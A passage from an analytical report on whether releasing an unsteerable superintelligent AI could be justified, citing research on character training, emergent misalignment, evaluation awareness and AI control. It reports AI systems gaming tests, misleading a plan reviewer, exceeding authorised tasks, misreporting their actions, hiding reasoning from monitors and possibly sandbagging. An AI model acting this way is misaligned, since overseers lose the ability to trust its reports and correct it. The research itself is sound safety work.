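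A preference that appears in a questionnaire might also have no influence on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reports reproducing the coherent rankings in seven models and predicting about 94% of the choices set aside for testing. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. A panel of other language models compared the entries without knowing what was at stake.

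| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A strong appeal to do well, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| A harmful cause, against no stated cause | 40.5% |

The models did better work when asked to, so they had room to improve, but they didn't try harder for outcomes they claimed to prefer (first row). They did do worse work for harmful causes, which Zhou and Ackerman chose because developers had probably trained the models against them. This is weak evidence that values developers work to instil affect behaviour more than values a model picks up by accident. The comparison isn't exact, because the harmful causes may have been more extreme than anything in the rankings.

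None of this evidence fits the forced choice closely. Developers had trained all of the models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment to follow instructions, so the models had already been steered. Mazeika and colleagues' method can reveal preferences that developers didn't intend, but it can't show what a model would have been like if developers hadn't steered it at all. The models also had no power over the outcomes they ranked, and a model with that power might act very differently from what its rankings suggest.

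The gap in capability is an even bigger problem. An AI that remakes galaxies will face choices that no human writer has described from experience, and it may have learned most of its skills by trial and error after it learned from human writing. Two AIs with different values can give the same answers to thousands of ordinary questions and still do completely different things with a star. Mazeika and colleagues' data come from models that answer questions, and extending the trends to a superintelligence assumes that nothing important changes on the way. The experiments do make it less plausible that an AI's values are a random draw from all possible goals, but they don't show whether those values would be good enough or whether they would last.

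### Human values as a standard

Even if training on human writing reliably produced human-like values, those values might not be good. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines arguments that our values are suspect because natural selection shaped them.

In an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it. Evolution may have worked like the pill. It favoured values that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and there is no obvious reason why these should match moral truth.

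Some debunking arguments target only particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the habit of giving our own species priority, while others target all moral values. Dale and Saad consider all these arguments extremely controversial and the sweeping ones the least plausible. Even the narrower ones are a problem, because an AI that learned from our writing would presumably learn our prejudices too. Dale and Saad think humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one.

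This makes the future with an aligned AI look less impressive, but it does little to support creating an unsteered one. The aligned-AI future is worth 1 on the scale by definition, so if it is morally mediocre, an AI that found the moral truth could create a future worth more than 1. But the debunking argument gives no reason to expect an AI to find it. Training an AI to predict text and earn rewards doesn't obviously lead it to moral truth any better than natural selection led humans there.

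One popular reply to debunking arguments undermines the hope that an AI would converge on our morality. The philosopher Sharon Street concludes that moral truths depend on the attitudes of the beings who make moral judgements. Dale and Saad explain that on this view, if we had evolved differently, the moral truths would have been different too. An AI with a very different history might therefore reason flawlessly and still arrive at a morality in which humans don't matter.

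Debunking arguments might also change the AI. Dale and Saad point out that a capable AI will probably come across them, even if its makers try hard to keep them away, and may drop some of its values in response. They compare it to a child in a strict religious home who hides her doubts until she can leave. An AI that had learned both kindness and prejudice from humans might decide after its release that both were accidents of evolution. It might still keep the kindness, but nobody could correct it if it gave that up too.

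### What each answer does to the odds

The answers lead to very different estimates of the same gamble. All the percentages in this table are invented. A good future is worth 0.8, a worthless one 0 and a bad one −1.

| If this is right | Good | Worthless | Bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence leads to moral truth | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.72 |
| Intelligence settles nothing, and training leaves alien goals | 1% | 98% | 1% | −0.002 |
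| Intelligence settles nothing, but training leaves human-like values | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.12 |

Human-like values make both good and bad futures more likely, since an AI that cares about minds can mistreat them on purpose or because its values are slightly wrong. Someone who assigns probabilities of 5%, 55% and 40% to the three rows would value release at about 0.08. That is better than an empty universe but much worse than humanity continuing, which is valued at 0.5. If she values the bad future at −2, the total falls just below 0, and most of the change comes from the third row. So evidence that language models absorb human values doesn't automatically favour releasing one.

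She would need about 67% confidence in the first row to prefer release to 0.5, assuming the bad future is back at −1 and the other two rows keep the same proportion to each other. If the first row depends on the first three premises, and those are independent, she has to be nearly 88% sure of each on average, which the state of philosophical opinion doesn't justify.

Greater intelligence might also make characters vary more without making them better on average. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) has low confidence that beings more sentient than humans would be more moral. He has high confidence that their moral views would vary more than ours, with the best being better than our best and the worst more malicious than our worst. He offers no empirical evidence for either guess. If the second is right, people who care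 most about preventing suffering have another reason to hold back from creating such an AI.

On the person-affecting view, even an unlikely convergence could make the AI worth releasing, depending on how much someone wants extra centuries of life. Suppose each of the four premises has an independent 50% chance of being true, and that the AI gives everyone 1,400 years of life if all four are true and kills everyone otherwise. The chance of help is then 6.25%, which is one-fifteenth of the 93.75% chance of death. That is more than the 1 in 34 needed to justify release if every year of life counts equally, but slightly less than the 1 in 13 needed on Bostrom's curve for people who value later years less.

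## Whether steering and checking are really impossible

The estimates so far all assume that nobody can choose, discover or correct an AI's values. If that assumption is false, developers don't have to leave those values to chance, and the case for creating an unsteerable AI mostly disappears, unless there is no time to build a better one. A few writers have argued that the assumption must hold for any superintelligent AI. Experiments on present systems can't settle what is possible for a superintelligence, but they show how much steering and checking developers can manage now.

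### Yampolskiy's case for uncontrollability

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He defines the control problem as how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. Computer scientists normally check that a problem can be solved before they invest in solving it, he says, but he knows of no proof, or even a rigorous argument, that this one can be.

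Yampolskiy recognises that the lack of a proof that the problem is solvable doesn't prove that it's impossible. He quotes Yudkowsky, who pointed out that "impossible" can mean that there is a mathematical proof, or only that the speaker can't see any way to do it. Yudkowsky also warned that calling friendly AI impossible in the strict sense is a claim about every possible mind and every method anyone will ever invent, which a single counterexample would refute. He thought it more likely that the problem was solvable but that nobody would solve it in time.

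Yampolskiy tries to show that steering and checking are impossible in the strict sense, but he sets a high bar for solving the problem. He considers only what he takes to be the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He grants that people can verify every line of a program that plays tic-tac-toe, and that research may lead to "Safer AI". But he doesn't count safer AI as a solution, because he thinks there is no such thing as partial safety when humanity's existence is at stake.

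Someone facing the forced choice doesn't need complete safety. If a partly steered AI had an 80% chance of producing the aligned-AI future and a 20% chance of leaving the universe empty, it would be worth 0.8, which is better than the 0.5 for humanity continuing. Yampolskiy's standard makes more sense for a danger that people face repeatedly. If they had to restrain an AI for a century, with a 1% chance of losing control each year, the chance of keeping control throughout would be $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. This worry applies much less to an AI that has good values and keeps them, because nobody has to restrain it.

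Yampolskiy's question is also broader than this report's. If developers gave an AI good values and then let it run the world, humanity would no longer be in control. But the AI wouldn't be unsteerable in the sense used here, because the developers would have chosen its values.

### What the halting problem proves

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, do offer a proof. It relies on the halting problem, which is to tell, for any computer program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this for every program. The new proof has four steps:

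1. Suppose someone has a perfect checker. Given any program and any input, it always answers correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program $T$ and any input $I$. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation and then, if $T$ stops, does something that harms people.
3. HaltHarm harms people if $T$ stops. If $T$ runs forever, HaltHarm never gets as far as the harmful part.
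4. The checker's answer about HaltHarm therefore reveals whether $T$ stops. Since this works for every $T$ and $I$, the checker would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so there is no perfect checker.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can reliably contain a superintelligence, if containing it means stopping it whenever it would do harm and letting it act otherwise. They assume that the superintelligence could run any program and that its input would be as complex as the state of the world.

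The proof rules out less than the paper's title suggests. Developers don't have to judge every possible program, because they can choose which one to build. It's easy to tell that a program that only prints today's date will stop, even though no procedure can decide this for all programs. The proof also allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". Such a checker might approve three designs in a thousand, all of them harmless, and turn down the rest, including many harmless ones, but developers could still build one of the three.

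A problem that is undecidable in general can still be solved in particular cases, as one of the paper's own illustrations shows. A busy beaver is a program of a given size that writes as many symbols as possible before stopping, and no general procedure can identify busy beavers. In 2016, nobody had yet managed to analyze about 40 tiny programs with five internal states, so it was unknown whether the five-state record holder was the best. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that it was.

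Alfonseca and colleagues reply that methods for proving software correct work only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a superintelligence useful enough to fight epidemics or poverty couldn't be so restricted. They may be right, but this is a judgement about engineering and not part of the theorem. They also admit that people run billions of programs every day without proof of safety and are confident, for all practical purposes, that none of them will start a nuclear war. They say computability theory can't answer whether people could be equally confident about a superintelligence.

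A guarantee would be valuable, but the forced choice depends on how likely the AI is to be good. In an earlier example, a test that was wrong about one design in ten still raised that chance from 10% to 50%. No theorem about perfect checkers rules out such a test.

### Training a character on purpose

AI companies already train their models to have a particular character, but they keep many of the details private. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a method that anyone can use. They tried it on three small language models with 11 characters, including a loving one, a sarcastic one and a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice.

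The researchers first wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each character. A larger model then answered questions while playing the character, and they trained the small model to prefer those answers to its own. Finally, the small model described its new character at length and held conversations with itself, and they trained it on 12,000 of the resulting texts.

To find out whether the character had changed, the researchers gave each model two traits from a list of about 150 and told it to adopt one without revealing which. Another model then judged from its answer which trait it had picked. Before training, the three models, which came from different companies, ranked the traits with an average correlation of 0.44, where 1 means identical rankings. After all three had trained on the loving character, the correlation was 0.87, and the models had changed in the intended direction.

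The characters were also fairly hard to dislodge. In one test, the original model answered a question, the trained model continued the conversation, and a classifier tried to recognise the trained character from the continuation. The classifier scored between 0.86 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 when the model was trained without the last stage.

This is good evidence that chance doesn't have to decide a small model's character. It is weaker evidence about values, because the experiment mostly measured the manner of the models' answers. A model that writes tenderly about all living beings might still do something terrible if it had the power. Maiya and colleagues also point out that using models as judges may have biased the results. Every model they trained had fewer than 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The method also works for bad characters,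 so it gives developers influence but doesn't ensure that they use it well.

### Training that changes more than anyone intended

Being able to change an AI's character is not enough to steer it if the changes have unpredicted side effects. In 2025, researchers found that training a language model to write code with security holes could make it misaligned on subjects unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that most of this broad misalignment disappeared when researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. The insecure code therefore can't have been the whole cause, and the model seems to have learned something from the apparent purpose of writing it.

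Steering can greatly reduce a model's misaligned answers without eliminating them. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, and its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%. They then adjusted its internal activity towards honesty while it answered. Two versions of this method lowered the rate to 24.2% and 20.8%.

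Preventing misalignment may be easier than repairing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a pattern of internal activity that existed before the harmful training. Training on each of four unrelated kinds of bad data relied on this pattern. When the researchers blocked it throughout training, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0%. When they added it to a model that had received no harmful training, misalignment rose to as much as 45.4%. Editing the network after the harmful training did not remove the disposition to misalignment. If stronger systems are similar, developers will have a better chance of setting an AI's values before release than of correcting them afterwards.

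Researchers can partly predict where the damage will appear. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it is broad but uneven, and that they could use a model's internal activity before the narrow training to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. But nobody has established why the effects of such narrow training spread so far. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the explanation contested and mentions evidence that measured misalignment changes substantially when different judges score the same answers. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the finding that the effect appears in models of many kinds and sizes.

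In emergent misalignment, training a model on one task also changes its behavior on others, and can give it values that nobody aimed for. But if a small amount of data can change a model's character this much, that character isn't fixed, and the experiments that prevented the change are a form of steering. The danger is more that developers will change a model's character by accident than that they can't change it at all.

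### Automated researchers and ten known failures

Even if people are too slow to find all the necessary fixes, AIs might find them faster. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as an automated researcher on ten common failures, including deception, power seeking, flattering users by agreeing with them, and answering confidently when unsure. For each failure, a team of five agents spent up to 48 hours trying to fix it in a small open model. The agents proposed training methods, tested each one with about half an hour of training, and shared their results. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers disqualified any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

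The leading method reduced the failure in all ten cases, even on a test the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But some improvements were modest. In two runs on flattery, the full team closed only about 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

For comparison, 28 experienced human researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On the seven failures the researchers covered, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

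An early experiment with a much stronger target matters more for the forced choice, because developers will need to steer systems more capable than the ones they already trust. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet and had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet's best version scored 65% on an alignment audit. The released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

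The researchers flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Some agents also tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their plans. None of the methods that the researchers reported as successes came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

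The biggest limitation is that the agents could fix only what somebody had already learned to measure. They could do nothing about a failure that was rare or new, or that appeared only after days of independent work. Steering of this kind therefore depends heavily on checking. If an AI looks good on every test but would behave badly after release, automated researchers would have no failure to correct. Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

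### Tests that a model recognises

A safety test is useful only if the AI behaves in the test roughly as it would elsewhere. Language models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes September 2025 work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AIs for deception. Schoen and colleagues inserted thoughts about being tested into models' written reasoning, or removed them, and this changed how often the models acted covertly. Evaluation awareness can therefore affect the behaviour that a test is supposed to measure.

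Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it has noticed that it is being tested. The same paper describes how the UK's AI Security Institute compared Claude Opus 4.5 with the newer Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was less likely to mention unprompted that it was in a test (2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%), but much more likely to identify the test when asked afterwards (45.5%, up from 12.5%).

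Researchers may be able to find signs of this awareness inside the network. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models studied, a simple statistical probe of internal activity could partly distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. It scored above 0.7 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This gives developers another way of checking, but it also means the models contain information about whether they are being tested, whether or not they act on it.

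The earlier example of a developer who could check AIs but not steer them shows how much awareness could cost. A quarter of her AIs were good, and her test had to let through fewer than one bad AI in three for a passing AI to be worth more than human life at 0.5. Suppose that a bad AI always fails unless it recognises the test, and always behaves well if it does. If one bad AI in ten recognises the test, a passing AI is worth about 0.77. If half of them do, it is worth

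$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.75\times 0.5}=0.4,$$

and she should keep the human future instead. Her test hasn't become worthless, since an unchecked AI would be worth 0.25, but it no longer justifies release.

### Better behaved but harder to check

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows that steering can improve while checking gets harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes it as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. The table gives some of the results.

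| What OpenAI measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked forbidden systems during extremely hard cybersecurity tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Received a flag for serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Showed awareness of being tested in the same coding work | 2.8% | 9.6% |

The first three rows look like successful steering. OpenAI built the test with warnings after it finished training Astra, so Astra can't have learned the answers in advance. The last row makes the results harder to interpret. To address this, OpenAI left out cases in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, and Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. But this removes only the cases where a model's reasoning mentions the test, and the results for Claude Opus 4.6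 suggest that a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

Outside testers were cautious about what their results showed. Astra rarely misbehaved in Apollo's tests, but Apollo concluded that this was not substantial evidence either way, because it had only three days to test and Astra often showed awareness of being tested (in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one). In simulated cybersecurity exercises, the AI Security Institute saw Astra attack targets outside its assigned task. Clear instructions greatly reduced these attacks in one comparison, from 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits to 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, and the institute doesn't yet know whether it would behave the same way in a real one.

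Developers have relied on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, to understand why it acts as it does. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought was less likely to reveal misbehaviour. Astra had more control over what it wrote there, could do more without writing out its reasoning, and could sometimes evade monitors when OpenAI told it to. OpenAI had used the chain of thought to judge the simulated coding work, so a small part of the improvement in the table may reflect less revealing reasoning. The news publication Transformer quotes OpenAI as saying that if Astra secretly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

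OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide substantial reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and most of the worrying results came from tests where OpenAI had asked the model to evade monitoring. The company is looking for other ways to check models, including by reading their internal activity. It warns that if later models decline in the same way, it will probably soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

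Some of this loss may result from companies' design choices. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used a design called a looped Transformer in Astra, and that several safety experts feared other companies would take the technique further, until humans could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI is fairly sure that the design didn't cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. Even so, if companies can choose how easy their designs are to check, they could agree to avoid the harder ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

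### A failed test that stopped a release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in OpenAI's tests than its predecessor. It sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had improved in other ways, such as giving up less often when a task became hard, but that OpenAI's head of safety systems didn't think this was enough.

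So tests can still find faults serious enough to stop a release, even at a company with strong commercial reasons to go ahead. Evaluation awareness also casts less doubt on a failed test than on a passed one. A model may behave well because it has detected the test, but there is no equally obvious reason for it to look worse than it is, unless it treats everything in the test as unreal. However, GPT-6.1 Astra's failures were visible, and a model better at hiding its aims might have passed.

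### How far the premise holds

Developers can already shift an AI's character, reduce particular failures and sometimes discover that they haven't reduced them enough. They can't yet do any of this reliably, and they may be getting worse at checking AIs while getting better at steering them. Partial steering isn't necessarily safer than none, since an AI with almost the right values could cause more suffering than one with alien goals.

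People disagree about what this implies for a superintelligence. Someone impressed by the automated researchers can hope that each generation of AI will help align the next, as Sonnet 5 did on a small scale with a slightly stronger model. Someone more worried by Astra can answer that this works only while people or trusted AIs can tell whether the stronger model has really improved. Yampolskiy would expect partial methods not to be enough for a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. No experiment has tested any of these expectations on a system powerful enough to shape the future irreversibly.

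The forced choice could arise even if no law of nature makes steering impossible. It could arise simply because nobody knows how to steer or check the strongest AI when somebody has to decide whether to release it. Yudkowsky guesses that the problem is solvable but that nobody will solve it in time. In that case the AI is unsteerable only for now, and a developer who waits may later be able to build one with better odds of turning out well.

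## Whether earlier or later creation is better

Waiting for better odds is also risky, because people die in the meantime and a catastrophe could destroy humanity before the developer releases anything. Whether waiting is better depends on how fast the AI is getting safer and how fast people are losing their chance to benefit from it.

### When waiting pays

Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with a simple rule for this trade-off. Let $p$ be the chance that release ends in disaster, and let $m$ be the background hazard, meaning the yearly chance that something else ends the story first. Suppose that only a successful release matters, so the value of life lived before it doesn't count. A short wait improves the chance of success, $1-p$, but reduces the chance of getting as far as a release. Waiting is better as long as

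$$\frac{\text{yearly fall in } p}{1-p} > m.$$

For example, if the risk is 50% and the background hazard is 2.5% a year, the risk has to fall by more than 1.25 percentage points a year to justify waiting.

The hazard of waiting depends on what the decision-maker values. For someone who cares about people now alive, it is the yearly chance that they die, and a remaining life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a constant 2.5% a year. On the impersonal view, it is the yearly chance that humanity dies out, which may be far lower. Suppose that chance is 0.1%, and that research steadily reduces the risk from AI, which starts at 50%, at a rate of 10% a year. Someone who cares about people now alive should then release the AI after about nine years, when the risk has fallen to 20%. Someone who takes the impersonal view should wait about 39 years, until the risk is about 1%.

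Under the same rule, older people have less reason to wait than younger people, because they are more likely to die in the meantime. If the risk is 50%, someone with a 10% chance of dying each year should wait only if the risk falls by more than five percentage points a year. Someone with a 1% chance should wait if it falls by more than half a point a year.

### Why the choice becomes now or never

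An unsteerable AI never gets safer, so the yearly fall in $p$ is zero and Binder's rule never favours waiting. But the rule ignores life before release, so it can't tell people whether to release the AI at all. To answer that, let $V$ be the value of releasing it today and $b$ the value of never releasing it. If the background hazard is constant, planning to release the AI after $t$ years is worth

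$$\left(1-e^{-mt}\right)b+e^{-mt}V.$$

This is a weighted average of $b$ and $V$, and a longer wait only shifts weight from $V$ to $b$, so no later date can be better than both extremes. If $V$ is higher, people should release the AI now, and if $b$ is higher, they should never release it.

Bostrom's delay models have this structure when safety progress is zero. The table gives some of the waiting times he calculates for people who want the longest expected life and value every year equally. The columns show the risk that launching today would kill everyone.

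| Yearly reduction in the risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 99% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never |
| 0.1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 58.1 years |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

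These percentages are relative, so a 10% reduction takes a risk of 50% down to 45% in the first year. If progress is very slow, launching early is better unless the risk is extreme, because deaths during the wait would outweigh the gain in safety. With no progress, never launching is best only if the risk is above the 97% threshold from the simple model.

The 58-year wait in the last column would be little use to most people alive today. By the launch, more than three-quarters of them would have died, and the risk would have fallen only to about 93%.

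Discounting the future makes never launching the best choice in many more cases. At a discount rate of 3% a year, this is the result in Bostrom's model when the risk is 50% and there is no safety progress. With safety progress of 0.1% a year, the best wait is 142 years at a risk of 50% and 825 years at 99%. Nobody alive today could expect to see either launch without some other way of extending life.

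### When a later date can still be best

The now-or-never result assumes that there is no safety progress, that people learn nothing while they wait, and that the background hazard stays the same.

Learning can justify a delay even if nobody can improve the AI. Bostrom models a weak safety test that a system with a true risk $r$ fails with probability $r$. The testers start with seven equally likely values of $r$, from 1% to 99%, so their average estimate is 50%. By Bayes' rule, a single pass lowers that average to about 20%, and a single failure raises it to about 80%. In his model, such tests become available only as safety work advances, but the same updates would apply if people could get a test without making the AI any safer.

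This test is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. Suppose the future would be worth 0.5 without the AI and either 1 or 0 with it. People should then release the AI if it passes and hold it back if it fails. The test raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.65, so it is worth a fairly long delay. But someone who maximises her own life expectancy on Bostrom's figures would accept even an 80% risk. She would release the AI whatever the result, so she has no reason to wait for it.

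A changing hazard can also favour a later date. Suppose (as an invented case) that an asteroid will kill everyone in exactly 30 years and only a helpful AI could stop it. The AI has the same odds as in the earlier life-expectancy example, with a 2% chance of helping and a 48% chance of doing nothing. Someone who would otherwise live until the asteroid arrives can expect

$$0.02\times1400+0.48\times30=42.4$$

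years if people release the AI today. If they wait until the last moment, she can expect 30 + 0.02 × 1,400 = 58 years. She has her 30 years either way, and only then takes the gamble.

This matters for the dying world in earlier sections, where releasing an unsteerable AI looked most defensible, because the argument for release may only support releasing it shortly before the end. Someone who would die of old age in ten years would do better with an immediate release, from which she can expect 32.8 years, than with a late one, from which she can expect only ten. Planning to wait until the final day would also be risky, because real catastrophes seldom have a known date and a collapsing society might lose the ability to release anything.

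### The case for earlier

The most direct argument for hurrying is that people are dying now. About 170,000 people die each day, so a year's delay means about 62 million die before an AI could help them. An aligned AI might save most of them, but an unsteerable AI with a 2% chance of helping would save only about 1.2 million on average, and it might kill everyone else.

Bostrom's models probably overstate the harm of a short delay. They use a constant 2.5% annual risk of death, which in a world of eight billion people means 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. This gives a ten-year-old the same chance of dying next year as a 90-year-old, although real deaths are concentrated in old age. At the actual death rate of just under 0.8%, a short wait is worthwhile if an AI with a 50% risk gets safer by at least about 0.4 percentage points a year, instead of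 1.25.

#### Background catastrophes

Humanity as a whole may also be in danger while it waits. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) describes the common view that humanity is in a "time of perils", in which it will either become secure or perish. Bostrom summarises earlier work by Aschenbrenner arguing that faster growth could get humanity through this period sooner, and so raise its chance of long-run survival even if it made the near term more dangerous.

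If a dangerous period has a 0.5% risk of extinction each year and lasts a century, humanity has about a 61% chance of surviving it. Shortening the period to 50 years at the same yearly risk raises that chance to 78%. Writers on the subject call this a state risk, because it builds up for as long as the danger lasts. Releasing an AI carries a transition risk, which people face once, when they release it. Hurrying reduces a state risk but not a transition risk, and an unsteerable AI ends the state risk only if it happens to protect humanity.

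*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, includes an argument that the background danger is larger than it looks. We can detect about $10^{22}$ stars but see no sign of aliens spreading among them, so some step between a bare planet and a galactic civilisation must be extremely hard. If that step is still ahead of us, something probably stops civilisations like ours. A runaway AI that spread through space would be as visible as the aliens it replaced, so it can't explain why we see nothing. The danger would have to be something else, and it would probably strike before anyone built such an AI.

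This would be a reason to hurry if the hard step is still ahead of us, but we may already have passed it, for example at the origin of life. One participant in the discussion thought the known dangers, even combined, didn't look deadly enough to stop nearly every civilisation. Another pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers and then stay at home, where we wouldn't see it.

#### The cost of empty galaxies

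On the total view, delay is a loss even if nobody dies, because stars are burning fuel that could support happy lives and some galaxies are moving out of reach. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that for each second we delay settling our supercluster of galaxies, we would lose the chance of more than a hundred trillion lives, even if the settlers were ordinary biological humans.

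Bostrom nevertheless concluded that a total utilitarian should care far more about whether good lives ever fill the galaxies than about when they start to. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a delay of thousands of years would waste only a tiny part of what they could support, while a disaster could waste all of it. He estimated that reducing the risk of such a disaster by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

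The argument also assumes that the settlers would have lives worth living. If they would suffer instead, every second of delay is a benefit.

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord raises a different doubt about speeding up history. He argues that the value of reaching every later stage of progress a year sooner depends on whether this would also make humanity end sooner, which nobody knows.

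Suppose a history has 100 years worth 1 each, followed by 900 years worth 10 each, for a total of 9,100. If people skip one of the early years and the end date stays the same, a year worth 10 replaces a year worth 1, and the total rises to 9,109. If the end also comes a year sooner, they only lose a year worth 1, and the total falls to 9,099.

Whether it is better for a civilisation run by an AI to begin earlier or later depends on what ends it. If it ends on a fixed date, when the stars run out of fuel, an earlier start gives it more time. If it destroys itself a certain number of years after it begins, an earlier start only brings its destruction forward.

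#### Good and the young Yudkowsky

The British statistician I. J. Good made one of the earliest arguments for hurrying. In a 1965 paper, he wrote that humanity's survival depended on building an "ultraintelligent machine" early. Such a machine would be better than any human at every intellectual task, including designing machines, so it could design still better ones. Good called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

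Nobody could count on an unsteerable AI to be docile, so Good's argument does not support releasing one. According to the writer James Barrat, Good also came to suspect late in life that he should have written "extinction" instead of "survival".

In the late 1990s, Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. He thought that if anything was truly worth doing, a superintelligence would find out what it was and do it, and if nothing was, people would lose nothing by building one. His argument didn't depend on the AI being docile.

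This argument overlooks the possibility that a superintelligence doesn't care about some things that matter. Yudkowsky came to accept this, and in autobiographical essays in 2008 he described his early view as a serious mistake. Someone who still expects moral convergence has some reason to hurry, but that reason is only as strong as her confidence in the convergence.

### The case for later

The main argument for waiting is that people may learn to steer AI. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing the unsteerable AI now is worth 0.25, never releasing any AI is worth less than that, and an aligned AI is worth 1. Waiting costs a fraction $c$ of whatever people could otherwise achieve. By the end of the wait, there is a chance $q$ that steering has become possible, and if it hasn't, people can still release the unsteered AI. Waiting is better if

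$$(1-c)\bigl[q+0.25(1-q)\bigr]>0.25.$$

If waiting reduces the value by 5%, $q$ has to be only about 1.8%, but if waiting halves the value, $q$ has to be more than one third.

A 5% loss takes much longer to build up on some views than on others:

| What people lose by waiting | Time until they lose 5% | Time until they lose half |
|---|---|---|
| Their own lives, at a hazard of 2.5% a year | 2 years | 28 years |
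| Humanity's survival, at an invented hazard of 0.1% a year | 51 years | 693 years |
| Only the unused stars, at 1% per ten million years | 50 million years | 500 million years |

The last row is very rough because it extends Bostrom's 2003 estimate in a straight line. Still, two people who agree on everything about the AI could reasonably want very different delays because one counts her neighbours' deaths and the other counts the risk of extinction.

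Waiting loses so little in this example because people can still create the AI later. Bostrom mentions a model by the economist Charles Jones in which people choose when to switch off a risky AI that speeds up growth. They can limit their exposure by stopping early. Nobody can do that with an unsteerable AI after release, so people can only be cautious beforehand.

The calculation with $q$ applies to people who would otherwise release the AI, and it shows that even they should often wait. If humanity could continue without AI at a value of 0.5, waiting would be better even if there were no chance of steering the AI.

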